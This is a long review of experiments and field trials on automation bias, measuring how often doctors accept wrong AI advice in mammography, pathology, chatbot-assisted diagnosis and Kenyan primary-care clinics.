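The best-known experiment is by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to assign 50 mammograms to categories on BI-RADS, a standard scale that guides whether a woman needs further tests. Each mammogram came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI system. The researchers had chosen these suggestions themselves, making the first ten correct and 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

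| Average experience with mammograms | Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 13 months | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| About 11 years | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The system's first ten suggestions were correct, which Sánchez says served to establish its credibility. Real products gain trust in a similar way. Health Imaging's *How 'mindlessly' following AI guidance impacts radiologist performance* quotes the researchers' concern that radiologists who trust a system may "stop critically engaging" with its results.

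Someone who starts with no opinion about a system's accuracy and then sees it get ten out of ten answers right should put the chance that the next answer is right at 11/12, or 92 per cent. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* reports that the inexperienced radiologists gave the system a median accuracy rating of nine out of ten and their own skill a two. For them, following the system's suggestions was reasonable given the first ten cases. But the system was right in only 70 per cent of the next 40 cases, and nobody told them. Because every participant saw the ten correct answers first, the experiment can't show how much of their deference those answers caused.

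The drop from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent compares mammograms that had right suggestions with others that had wrong ones. The radiologists never read any without the system, so their unaided performance is unknown. If the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were harder than the rest, part of the gap would have existed anyway. Difficulty is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since even the accuracy of radiologists with 11 years' experience fell by 37 percentage points.

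A smaller experiment, described by Sánchez, did include unaided readings. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers found a median of 71 per cent without the AI but only 39 per cent with it. These missed cancers are errors of omission, whereas the wrong suggestions in the larger experiment produced errors of commission. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that eye-tracking showed readers looking at these cancers less often and for less time, which fits the attention-based explanation of automation bias. However, the researchers deliberately included an unusually large number of AI errors, and ten readers is a small sample.

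### Biased models and heat maps

A model can also make the same error for a whole group of patients. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, studied such errors with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each received up to nine vignettes about patients with acute respiratory failure, which included symptoms, test results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) were causes.

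The first two vignettes had no AI advice. Six others included AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a model that predicted pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw a heat map with each prediction.

| Advice | Accuracy compared with 73.0% unaided, in percentage points |
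|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 |

Without heat maps, one biased prediction in five would cancel the benefit of the standard ones (0.8 × 2.9 ≈ 0.2 × 11.3). Most of the damage came from clinicians diagnosing diseases the patients did not have, according to MDedge's *Systemic Bias in AI Models May Undermine Diagnostic Accuracy*.

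Jabbour told MDedge that the team had meant the bias to be obvious from the heat maps and expected clinicians to stop relying on the model. In one X-ray, for example, the coloured areas lay outside the lungs, on features such as bone density that reveal a patient's age. But the heat maps recovered only 2.3 of the 11.3 points of lost accuracy, a difference that could be due to chance. The margin of error runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the experiment does not rule out a useful benefit, although the heat maps did not restore normal accuracy.

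One likely reason is that a heat map shows which parts of an image a model used but not what it inferred from them. A clinician who sees a collarbone highlighted has to work out that the model is estimating the patient's age and treating it as a sign of pneumonia. The participants' median age was 34 and they were not imaging specialists, so radiologists might have done better.

Other experiments also give little reason to rely on explanations as a safeguard. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans with 82.5 per cent accuracy unaided, 87.7 per cent with an AI prediction and 88.5 per cent with a prediction and an image explanation. The gain from adding the explanation was not statistically significant. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision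 making* cites an experiment on psychiatric medicines in which explanations did not protect users from deliberately poor recommendations. In the skin cancer experiment by Xu and colleagues, written explanations made laypeople follow wrong advice more often.

### A classification that patients' outcomes contradicted

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether doctors lose trust in a bad tool once they see how their patients fare. They ran two online experiments with a total of 223 physicians. In the first, 105 of them treated 60 fictitious patients who had an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as barely sensitive. For each patient, the physician chose whether to give the drug and then immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

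The classification was meaningless. In both groups 70 per cent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 per cent without it, so the drug's true effectiveness was 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. The figures for recoveries and untreated patients in this table are calculated from the physicians' average choices.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled barely sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 30 | 30 |
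| Share given the drug | 89% | 56% |
| Expected recoveries | 19 | 14 |
| Untreated patients each physician saw | 3 | 13 |
| Physicians' average rating of the drug's effectiveness | 69.5 | 51 |

The physicians' own choices made the false labels look true. They gave the drug to more of the "highly sensitive" patients, so more of those patients recovered. They also saw only about three untreated patients in that group, too few to learn how many would have recovered without the drug. Their rating for the other group, where they had a reasonable comparison, was almost exactly right. If they had treated the "barely sensitive" patients at the same higher rate, about five more of them would have recovered.

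In the second experiment the drug had no effect on anyone, but the physicians failed to recognise this. The result is little evidence about AI in particular, because Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern in members of the public with a classification they did not present as AI-based. Physicians' opinions of AI, or of this system's reliability, did not predict how often they gave the drug. In practice, doctors also have trial results and a patient's history to go on. But the experiment still shows a weakness in any plan to let doctors discover a tool's faults through use, because if the tool influences who receives treatment, the outcomes doctors see are no longer an independent check on it.

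### Smaller effects in pathology

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, used a working AI model's own errors instead of planting them. They asked 28 pathology experts, mostly with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. The experts did this first without the model's estimate and then, at least two weeks later, with it. An answer counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25 per cent, the minimum for a type of DNA test.

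In 38 of the 560 assisted readings, or 7 per cent, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong prediction. Experts corrected 29 wrong answers after seeing right predictions. By this measure the advice did slightly more harm than good, although the experts' average error fell from 14.4 to 12.0 percentage points. The two measures can differ because an estimate can improve from 60 to 45 per cent without affecting the test, while a change from 26 to 24 crosses the threshold.

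Half of the images had a ten-second countdown. Experts abandoned a right answer 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it. The wrong answers they switched to were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, but there were too few cases to be sure of that difference.

The 7 per cent figure would be higher if Rosbach and colleagues had counted only the readings in which the expert was right and the model wrong, because only in those could an expert give up a right answer for the model's wrong one. If there were 100 such readings (an invented number), the experts would have given up the right answer in 38 per cent of them. However, some experts would have changed their answer on a second look even without AI, and the experiment had no comparison group to measure this.

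The lowest figure comes from a trial of PulmoFoundation, an AI system for lung tissue. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight pathologists diagnosed 658 cases both with and without the system, four weeks apart. Their accuracy was 83.2 per cent without it and 91.7 per cent with it. The system's prediction was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 assisted readings (2.3 per cent). If all eight pathologists saw the same prediction for each case, those 120 readings came from 15 cases.

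The pathologists' final diagnosis matched the AI's wrong prediction in 93 of the 120 readings. In 81 of these they had also been wrong without AI, so they lost 12 right answers, or 0.2 per cent of all readings. By this measure the trial was very safe, but mainly because the system was so accurate. The pathologists could have been right without AI in at most 39 of the 120 readings, so the 12 right answers they lost were at least 31 per cent of those they could have lost. Their resistance rate was therefore 68 per cent or less. The published totals imply an adoption rate of about 60 per cent, so both rates are compatible with the round figure of 65 per cent used earlier to illustrate the reliance formula.

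These pathologists made more errors by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice. About 340 of their final diagnoses were wrong when the system's prediction was right, and 94 were wrong when the prediction was also wrong. A warning to distrust the system could easily have made their results worse.

That would not hold for every use of the same system. In a separate study of consecutive patients, Guo and colleagues used it to predict from the main tumour whether cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. It wrongly predicted spread in 95 of 300 patients who had none. A pathologist who had learned, with good reason, to trust the system on the trial's tasks and then used it for this one would be in much the same position as the radiologists after their ten correct suggestions.

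### Why the figures differ so much

| Experiment | Share of advice that was wrong | Reported harm | What the harm is measured against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaube and colleagues | 25% | About 40 points of accuracy | Cases with right advice |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 30% | 37 to 60 points | Mammograms with right suggestions |
| Jabbour and colleagues | 50% from a biased model | 11 points | Unaided accuracy |
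| Rosbach and colleagues | Substantial errors on about half of the images | 7% of readings | All assisted readings |
| Guo and colleagues | 2.3% | 0.2% of readings | All assisted readings |

The choice of comparison can change a result considerably. If Jabbour and colleagues had compared biased advice with standard advice, as the mammography experiment in effect did, they would have found a loss of 14.2 points instead of 11.3. They also averaged over three diagnoses per patient. If a biased prediction was wrong about only one of the three, an overall loss of 11.3 points would mean a loss of about 34 points on that diagnosis.

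The share of wrong advice has an even larger effect on any figure that covers all cases. With 30 per cent of suggestions wrong, the inexperienced radiologists' accuracy over the last 40 mammograms was 61.7 per cent (0.7 × 79.7 + 0.3 × 19.8). If only 2.3 per cent had been wrong, as in the lung trial, and they had responded to right and wrong suggestions in the same way, it would have been 78.3 per cent, simply because they would have seen fewer wrong suggestions. However, they might check less when errors are rare, which would make each error more dangerous. None of these experiments varied the share of wrong advice while keeping everything else the same, so they cannot show how strong that effect is.

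The difficulty of a case matters because wrong advice can spoil only an answer the doctor would otherwise have got right. A real model's mistakes tend to fall on cases that people also find hard. Without the system's help, the lung pathologists were wrong in at least 68 per cent of the readings where the system was wrong, compared with 17 per cent of all readings. Researchers can plant errors on easy cases, so planted errors may put more right answers at risk than natural ones do, although an error on an easy case should also be easier to notice.

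Experience protects doctors to some extent, but the evidence is less consistent than the mammography results suggest, and the very experienced group in those results had only five radiologists. In the tumour-cell experiment, more experienced experts moved their estimates less towards the model's, which would protect them from bad advice but also make them benefit less from good advice. Older software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms may have harmed the best readers most. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) cites an analysis by Povyakalo and colleagues in which that software raised the share of cancers found by the weakest readers by 1.6 percentage points and lowered it by 14.5 points for the six strongest, effects that an average over all the readers would have hidden.

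## Experiments with doctors who consult a chatbot

The best-known trials of doctors given a chatbot tested whether GPT-4 helps them, but did not measure the effects of its errors. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found that 25 US doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher on difficult cases than 25 without it. In their second trial, which *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises, doctors with GPT-4 did better on patient-care tasks but took longer.

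In the first trial, GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent, so the doctors who used it got little of its potential benefit. Goh and colleagues suggest that prompts may explain this, because they had refined the prompt for the solo runs while the doctors wrote their own. But the doctors may also have ignored good advice, or corrected some answers and abandoned others that were right. An average score cannot show which of these happened. To find out, researchers have to know when the advice was wrong, and preferably what the doctor would have answered without it.

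### The Lahore trial

Qazi and colleagues, at the Lahore University of Management Sciences in Pakistan, tested how a chatbot's errors affect doctors' diagnoses. *NEJM AI** published the trial in 2026, after a preprint titled *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Between June and August 2025, 44 doctors each had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

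For each case, the doctors could consult a recommendation from GPT-4o as well as ordinary medical references. Half the doctors, chosen at random, received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. The trial's registration, reproduced on ClinicalTrials.Veeva as *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant, and says trained doctors should be able to identify them.

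Three doctors marked the answers without knowing which group each came from. The main score was based on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps, much as in the trial by Goh and colleagues.

| | No planted errors | Errors planted in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
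| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

The 95 per cent confidence interval for the 14-point difference is 8.3 to 19.7 points, so chance is a poor explanation, even with only 22 doctors in each group.

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the second group's cases came with sound advice. If the doctors did as well on those cases as the comparison group, they chose the right diagnosis in about 62 per cent of the cases with planted errors (2 × 76.1 − 90.5 = 61.7), 29 points lower than with sound advice. The true gap would be smaller if doctors who caught one error also became suspicious of good recommendations and did worse on those cases.

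Consulting the chatbot was also optional, and about 70 per cent of participants in both groups did so, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors. The recommendations could not mislead doctors who never opened them, so the drop among those who did may have been closer to 41 points (28.8 / 0.7).

The comparison group received AI advice without planted errors, and no group worked without AI. The 29-point gap therefore combines the harm from bad advice with the lost benefit of good advice. Suppose, for illustration, that doctors working alone would have diagnosed 75 per cent of the affected cases correctly. Bad advice would then have lowered their accuracy by 13 points, and good advice would have raised it by 16. If they would have diagnosed only 62 per cent correctly alone, the bad advice would not have lowered their accuracy at all.

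The same team's earlier trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, did include doctors without AI. The 58 doctors who completed it had all been trained in AI. Those with GPT-4o scored 71.4 per cent, compared with 42.6 per cent for those with only conventional resources. If the two trials are compared at face value, doctors whose chatbot was wrong half the time (73.3 per cent) did far better than doctors without one.

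That comparison is loose, because doctors with sound advice scored 13.5 points lower in the earlier trial than in the later one, so the cases, the participants or the marking must have differed. The scoring also gives credit for reasonable alternatives and next steps, which a recommendation with a wrong diagnosis may still contain. Together, the two trials give some reason to think that the chatbot's benefits were large for these doctors, but they don't establish how much harm the planted errors did.

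However, deferring to the AI would have led to worse results in some cases. The doctors in the earlier trial outperformed it in 31 per cent of cases, according to LUMS, the team's university. Qazi attributed this to warning signs and contextual factors that the AI seemed to miss.

The evidence of harm is clearer among medical students. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 111 students to different conditions, including one without an AI explanation. Misleading explanations reduced diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. Qualified doctors have more knowledge with which to judge a wrong explanation, but they also start with more correct diagnoses that it could lead them to abandon.

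The Lahore trial also could not show whether AI training reduces automation bias, because all 44 doctors had taken the course and there was no untrained group for comparison. Ashoo (2026), in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, writes that the training made no difference, but the doctors might have done even worse without it. The trial does show that automation bias remained a large problem after 20 hours of instruction. The team went on to test a behavioural nudge with 72 doctors in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

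### Whether any wrong source would do the same

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information from any source would lower doctors' scores. A colleague with three mistaken opinions, or a reference book with three wrong entries, might have misled the Lahore doctors just as much. If so, the trial measured the effect of misinformation, and calling the result automation bias overstates the finding.

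A direct test would give two groups of doctors the same wrong recommendation and tell one group that it came from a chatbot and the other that it came from a colleague. The Lahore trial did not do this. Gaube and colleagues ran a similar test with chest X-rays and found that wrong advice misled doctors about equally whether it was labelled as coming from an AI system or an experienced radiologist, which supports the critics. But the advice in their study was much shorter than a chatbot's answer, and a long, fluent argument might be more persuasive under one label than the other. In his review, Sánchez calls it plausible that generative models make automation bias more likely than older tools do, but he found no study that had tested this directly.

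The objection is therefore sound about the cause, since nobody has shown that these doctors trusted a machine more than they would have trusted a person. It is weaker against the practical conclusion, because a patient with the wrong diagnosis is no better off if a colleague would have caused the same mistake. The doctors were also supposed to be able to catch the planted errors, and they had references to check them against.

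If doctors defer equally to every source, the danger of each depends on how often doctors consult it and how often it is wrong. A chatbot that makes fewer mistakes than a colleague would then be safer to consult. The chatbot in the Lahore trial was wrong by design in half the cases, far more often than a doctor would expect from a good source, and the doctors received no feedback that might have revealed this.

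### Right answers gained and given up

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues recorded each doctor's own answer before showing the advice. This avoids the main gap in the Lahore trial because it shows which correct answers doctors changed to wrong ones after seeing the advice. The study included 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries, who each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease, for a total of 736 decisions.

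The assistant, CORA, searched a collection of guidelines and a textbook, then gave an answer with the passages it had used. It used Llama-4 Scout, an open model that a clinic could run on its own computers. The physicians answered a question unaided, read CORA's answer and passages, judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and then kept or changed their own answer. The invitation did not mention that some of CORA's answers were wrong.

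Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. They changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones, an average of 2.4 gained and 0.5 lost per physician out of 16 answers. The published counts make it possible to work out where these changes happened.

| Before the physician saw the advice | Decisions | Physician right in the end |
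|---|---|---|
| Both right | 473 | 467 |
| Physician wrong, CORA right | 171 | 110 |
| Physician right, CORA wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Both wrong | 44 | 0 |
| Total | 736 | 608 |

The adoption rate was 110/171, or 64.3 per cent, and the resistance rate was 31/48, or 64.6 per cent. Both are very close to the 65 per cent in the earlier worked example on reliance, so these physicians could partly tell good advice from bad. A physician who always followed the assistant would have had an adoption rate of 100 per cent and a resistance rate of zero.

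The physicians would still have been right more often if they had always followed CORA's advice. CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5 per cent), about five points above the physicians' final accuracy. The physicians rejected good advice 61 times when they were wrong, and accepted bad advice 17 times when they were right. The lung pathologists who worked with PulmoFoundation showed the same imbalance. However, these totals count every mistake equally, and a physician who gives up a correct diagnosis of melanoma does more damage than one who rejects advice that would have corrected a diagnosis of rosacea.

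Chanda and colleagues caution that some physicians might have improved simply by thinking again, because everyone worked unaided first and no comparison group reconsidered without CORA. Thinking again probably explains little of the gain, however. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers, all when CORA had the right answer. They corrected none of the 44 wrong answers for which CORA was also wrong, although a second look alone should have led them to correct at least a few. This argument is not conclusive, because those 44 questions may have been unusually hard.

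If the doctors and the assistant had made errors independently at these rates, both would have been wrong in about 27 decisions instead of 44, so agreement between a doctor and an assistant is weaker confirmation than it appears.

Doctors gave up about a third of their right answers when wrong advice contradicted them. Wrong advice barely lowered the accuracy of the primary care doctors that Xu and colleagues tested, but few of their answers were right to begin with.

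### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

In this experiment, physicians who thought a passage supported CORA's answer were much more willing to adopt it, whether it was right or wrong. Developers often present citations as a safeguard because a doctor who can see the source can check the claim.

| | At least one passage seemed to support CORA | No passage seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
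| Physician wrong, CORA right: adopted the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

The share of physicians who resisted wrong advice fell from 92 to 34.8 per cent when a citation seemed to support the advice. Both figures come from small counts. If four more of the 23 physicians shown the citation had kept their answers, 34.8 per cent would have become 52. The confidence intervals do not overlap (79.2 to 100 per cent without the citation, 17.2 to 52.6 per cent with it), so chance alone probably did not produce the gap, but its exact size is very uncertain.

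The cause of the gap is also uncertain, because the researchers did not assign supportive citations at random. The physicians rated each passage after seeing CORA's answer, and weak knowledge could have caused both a favourable rating and a change of mind. A physician who knew the subject well would be more likely to see that a passage fell short and to keep the right answer, while one who had half guessed might find the same passage convincing and switch. The researchers told the physicians to judge the passages separately from whether they thought the answer was correct, but people may not be able to do that fully.

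Other experiments suggest that citations could have an effect. Chanda and colleagues cite a study by Ding and colleagues in which citations raised people's trust in an LLM's answers even when the researchers had picked the citations at random. The participants were not experts, and they reported how much they trusted the answers instead of making medical decisions. *AI Consilium* describes a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which LLM explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis, although the explanations contained a fair number of errors.

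Relying on the citations was mostly sensible. In 144 decisions, a passage seemed to support CORA and only one of the two, CORA or the physician, was right. CORA was right in 121 of them, or 84 per cent. If the physicians had rejected CORA's answer whenever a passage seemed to support it, they would have kept the 15 right answers they gave up but lost 93 corrections. They were arguably too sceptical when no passage seemed to help. CORA was right in 50 of those 75 disagreements, and the physicians followed it in only 17 of the 50.

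A warning to distrust citations would therefore do more harm than good here. The dangerous passages concern the right disease or drug but do not establish the answer, and they are hard to recognise because they resemble the useful ones. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that would randomly pair right and wrong answers with passages that support them, passages that only match the topic, passages that contradict them, or no passages. This would show whether the appearance of support alone changes doctors' minds.

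The experiment differed from a clinic in ways that could have skewed the result in either direction. The physicians had to rate every passage before giving a final answer, and the software highlighted the relevant sentences, so they probably read the sources more closely than a busy doctor would. But the researchers hid the names of the guidelines and the textbook. A doctor who saw that a passage came from a European guideline might have found it more persuasive.

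A stronger model would give fewer wrong answers. GPT-5 with the same search system got 93.0 per cent of the multiple-choice questions right in a test without physicians. On free-text questions from case reports published after its training, it scored 80.5 per cent, 3.4 points more than without the search. The two tests were marked differently, so the scores are not directly comparable. They still suggest that a strong model with citations makes many mistakes on unusual cases. Both tests also excluded more than half of the questions because the search had not found enough relevant text. Chanda's experiment cannot show how often doctors would catch a stronger model's remaining errors.

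Chatbots' citations may become reliable more slowly than their answers. Ashoo cites a 2026 study of medical assessments by GPT-3.5, o3-mini and GPT-5, in which the evidence supported only 60 to 65 per cent of what the models produced. The range was this narrow even though GPT-5 is far more capable than GPT-3.5.

### A model's own mistakes on rare diseases

Doctors have most reason to consult a chatbot about diseases they seldom see. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested such consultations with 28 doctors at West China Hospital, using real admission records of patients with rare blood diseases and planting no errors. Even the best of seven models, an early version of ChatGPT-o1, included the right diagnosis among its ten suggestions for only 70.3 per cent of 158 records.

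Each doctor diagnosed five patients, first alone, then with a list of ten suggestions from ChatGPT-o1, and finally with its analysis and reasoning. Recently qualified doctors and specialists from other fields improved significantly, and after seeing the list they no longer differed significantly from the blood specialists. The blood specialists, who had done much better alone, did not improve significantly.

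When the list lacked the right diagnosis, the odds that a doctor's answer failed to improve or got worse were about 46 times as high as when the list included it. This figure is less alarming than it sounds, because doctors are unlikely to improve their answers using a list that lacks the right diagnosis. Yu and colleagues combined answers that stayed the same with answers that got worse, so the ratio cannot separate a useless list from a harmful one, though they do report that some answers got worse. The size of the ratio is also very uncertain, with a confidence interval from about 6 to 5,868.

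In the third step, showing doctors the model's reasoning did not help them recover from a list that lacked the right diagnosis; the odds ratio was 54, about the same as before. The reasoning supported diagnoses already on the list and gave doctors little reason to consider others, even though a false step in a written argument might seem easier to spot than a missing diagnosis.

The doctors rated the model's information as less useful when it was wrong. But they did so only after learning the true diagnosis, so the lower ratings do not mean they had noticed the errors in time.

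### Finding false statements in a chatbot's answer

The physicians who used CORA could see that something might be wrong when its answer differed from the one they had just given. Readers get no such warning when a false detail in a long answer contradicts nothing they have written down. Ashoo describes a study, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in September 2026, in which junior clinicians reviewed medical information from GPT-4o in simulated encounters. They detected only 15.8 per cent of the hallucinations, and 13 per cent of the clinicians found none.

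This figure is not comparable with the 64.6 per cent resistance rate in Chanda's experiment. Some hallucinations would not have changed what a clinician did, so missing them harms nobody. A detection rate should also be read alongside the false-alarm rate, because a clinician who marked every statement as false would detect every hallucination. Still, a miss rate of 84.2 per cent is much worse than the invented rate in the report's first worked example, where a doctor missed half the serious errors. Using it there, with the other numbers unchanged, would raise the injuries from four to nearly seven per thousand answers.

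Clinicians were no better at detecting false statements when the clinical stakes were higher, which suggests they were not saving their attention for the dangerous cases. They may have lacked the knowledge to recognise the false statements, in which case telling them to be more careful would achieve little. Or the simulated emergencies may not have felt real. The participants were inexperienced, and Ashoo notes that the findings do not extend to senior doctors.

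Seniority does not reliably protect doctors against deliberately misleading AI advice either. *Adversarial AI easily manipulates expert physician decisions* (Yesil, 2026) describes an October 2026 trial in which such advice led 190 of 225 physicians to make at least one harmful choice in simulated cases.

Ashoo doubts that thoroughly checking a chatbot's answer is practical. A doctor would have to confirm that each source exists and contains the claim, that the chatbot interpreted it correctly, and that the conclusion follows from all the evidence and suits the patient. The last two steps can take as long as answering the question from scratch, so Ashoo asks why anyone would use the chatbot.

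For questions with a single answer, a doctor could check only those on which the chatbot disagrees with them. In Chanda's experiment, the physicians would have had to look up between 219 and 263 of 736 questions, depending on how often they and CORA gave different wrong answers. Those would have included all 48 decisions in which CORA was wrong and the physician had been right. This method would have missed any question on which both gave the same wrong answer. It would also be much harder to apply to a treatment plan or a summary, where the doctor may have no complete version of their own to compare and the most serious error may be something the chatbot left out.

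## Observation and trials in working clinics

Studies in working clinics observe an AI tool's errors as they occur in normal use, with real patients who can get worse, go to hospital or die. The most detailed evidence of this kind comes from Penda Health, a private company that runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and diagnose and prescribe without a doctor. In 2024 Penda added AI Consult, a tool based on GPT-4o, to its electronic records. Researchers have since published a review of its advice, a comparison of clinicians with and without it, and a randomised trial.

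### Harmful and helpful advice in Penda's records

In the first version, clinicians clicked a button to get advice on their notes. They did so in 47 per cent of 78,366 consultations between July and September 2024. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had Kenyan doctors review 1,469 of these consultations.

The doctors found hallucinations in 50 of the consultations (3.4 per cent). Many came from abbreviations or drug names. For example, a clinician used "FGC" for "fair general condition", and the model expanded it to "female genital circumcision". The 3.4 per cent rate is not comparable with the 1.47 per cent reported for AI scribes, because that figure is a percentage of sentences rather than consultations.

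Harmful recommendations were more common, appearing in 115 consultations (7.8 per cent). The reviewers classed 37 of these as major safety concerns and 78 as minor. Most involved an unsuitable medicine or a serious possible diagnosis that the model left out. The reviewers also looked for risks in the clinicians' own notes and checked whether the final notes had changed after the advice.

| | Consultations | What happened | Share |
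|---|---|---|---|
| The tool gave harmful advice | 115 | The clinician adopted it in 67 (25 fully, 42 partly) | 58% |
| The clinician's first notes contained a risk | 547 | The advice reduced it in 118 (67 fully, 51 partly) | 22% |

The tool reduced a larger number of risks than it introduced. But clinicians adopted more than half of its harmful advice, and most of the existing risks remained. The tool gave helpful guidance in 480 cases where the clinician had a risky plan. Clinicians acted on it in 118 of these (25 per cent) and kept to their plan in the other 362, so a lack of warnings does not explain why most risks remained.

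Inertia, rather than a preference for bad advice over good, could explain much of the gap in these figures. A later audit found that in most of the cases marked as major concerns, the model had endorsed a wrong test or treatment that was already in the clinician's notes. Clinicians counted as adopting that advice if they changed nothing, whereas reducing a risk meant editing the plan. They made no changes in response to the tool in 62 per cent of consultations. The endorsements still matter, because a clinician who was unsure about a prescription may have taken the model's agreement as a second opinion.

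Penda's own quality team checked the follow-up records and found no patients injured by the harmful advice. That is reassuring, but 67 cases are too few to prove much. When an event has not happened in *n* cases, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, which here is 4.5 per cent. At that rate, the harmful advice would injure about two patients per 1,000 consultations (67/1,469 × 0.045). The review also had no comparison group, and clinicians may have asked for advice mainly on difficult cases.

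### Warnings that clinicians did not act on

Penda redesigned the tool in January 2025 so that clinicians no longer had to ask for advice. The new version checked the notes whenever a clinician finished a section, then showed a green tick, a yellow bell, or a red pop-up that the clinician had to acknowledge. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), a study by Penda and OpenAI, compared nearly 40,000 visits to clinicians with and without access to the tool. Penda chose at random which clinicians had access.

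A panel of 108 doctors rated a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. After a one-month introduction, clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer treatment error for every 14 visits. But the raters often disagreed about what counted as an error, and the tool encouraged longer notes, which may have made the care look better to people who saw only the notes. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

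The tool had little effect on treatment in the first month. It also ran, with its warnings hidden, for clinicians without access, so the researchers could compare the share of visits in each group that ended with an unresolved red warning. At first the share was 35 to 40 per cent in both groups. Penda then fixed technical faults, coached the clinicians and showed them how they ranked against their colleagues. The share fell to 20 per cent among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40 per cent among the others.

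Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, including one about a death in each group. The tool had generated red warnings in both fatal cases. One patient was a young adult with chest pain, whose clinician had no access to the tool and so could not see the warning. The other was an infant with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen, for whom the tool recommended giving oxygen. The infant's clinician may never have seen the warning, because the display was unreliable at that stage. Penda's reviewers found no report in which the tool's advice had created a new risk.

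When Penda telephoned patients eight days after their visit, 3.8 per cent of those whose clinician had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent of the others. The difference could be due to chance, and about 60 per cent of patients did not answer. Whether patients seek care elsewhere can also be a poor guide to the quality of their care. Patients who the raters judged had received unsuitable medicines were less likely to do so than those who had received only suitable ones (7.9 against 12.3 per cent). Patients who wanted an antibiotic and got one may be satisfied whether or not they needed it.

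### The randomised trial at Penda

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested the redesigned tool between April and July 2025. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Doctors judged each case without knowing which group the patient was in.

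Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 per cent) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0 per cent) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinical officers, however, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The interval includes 1, so the difference could be due to chance.

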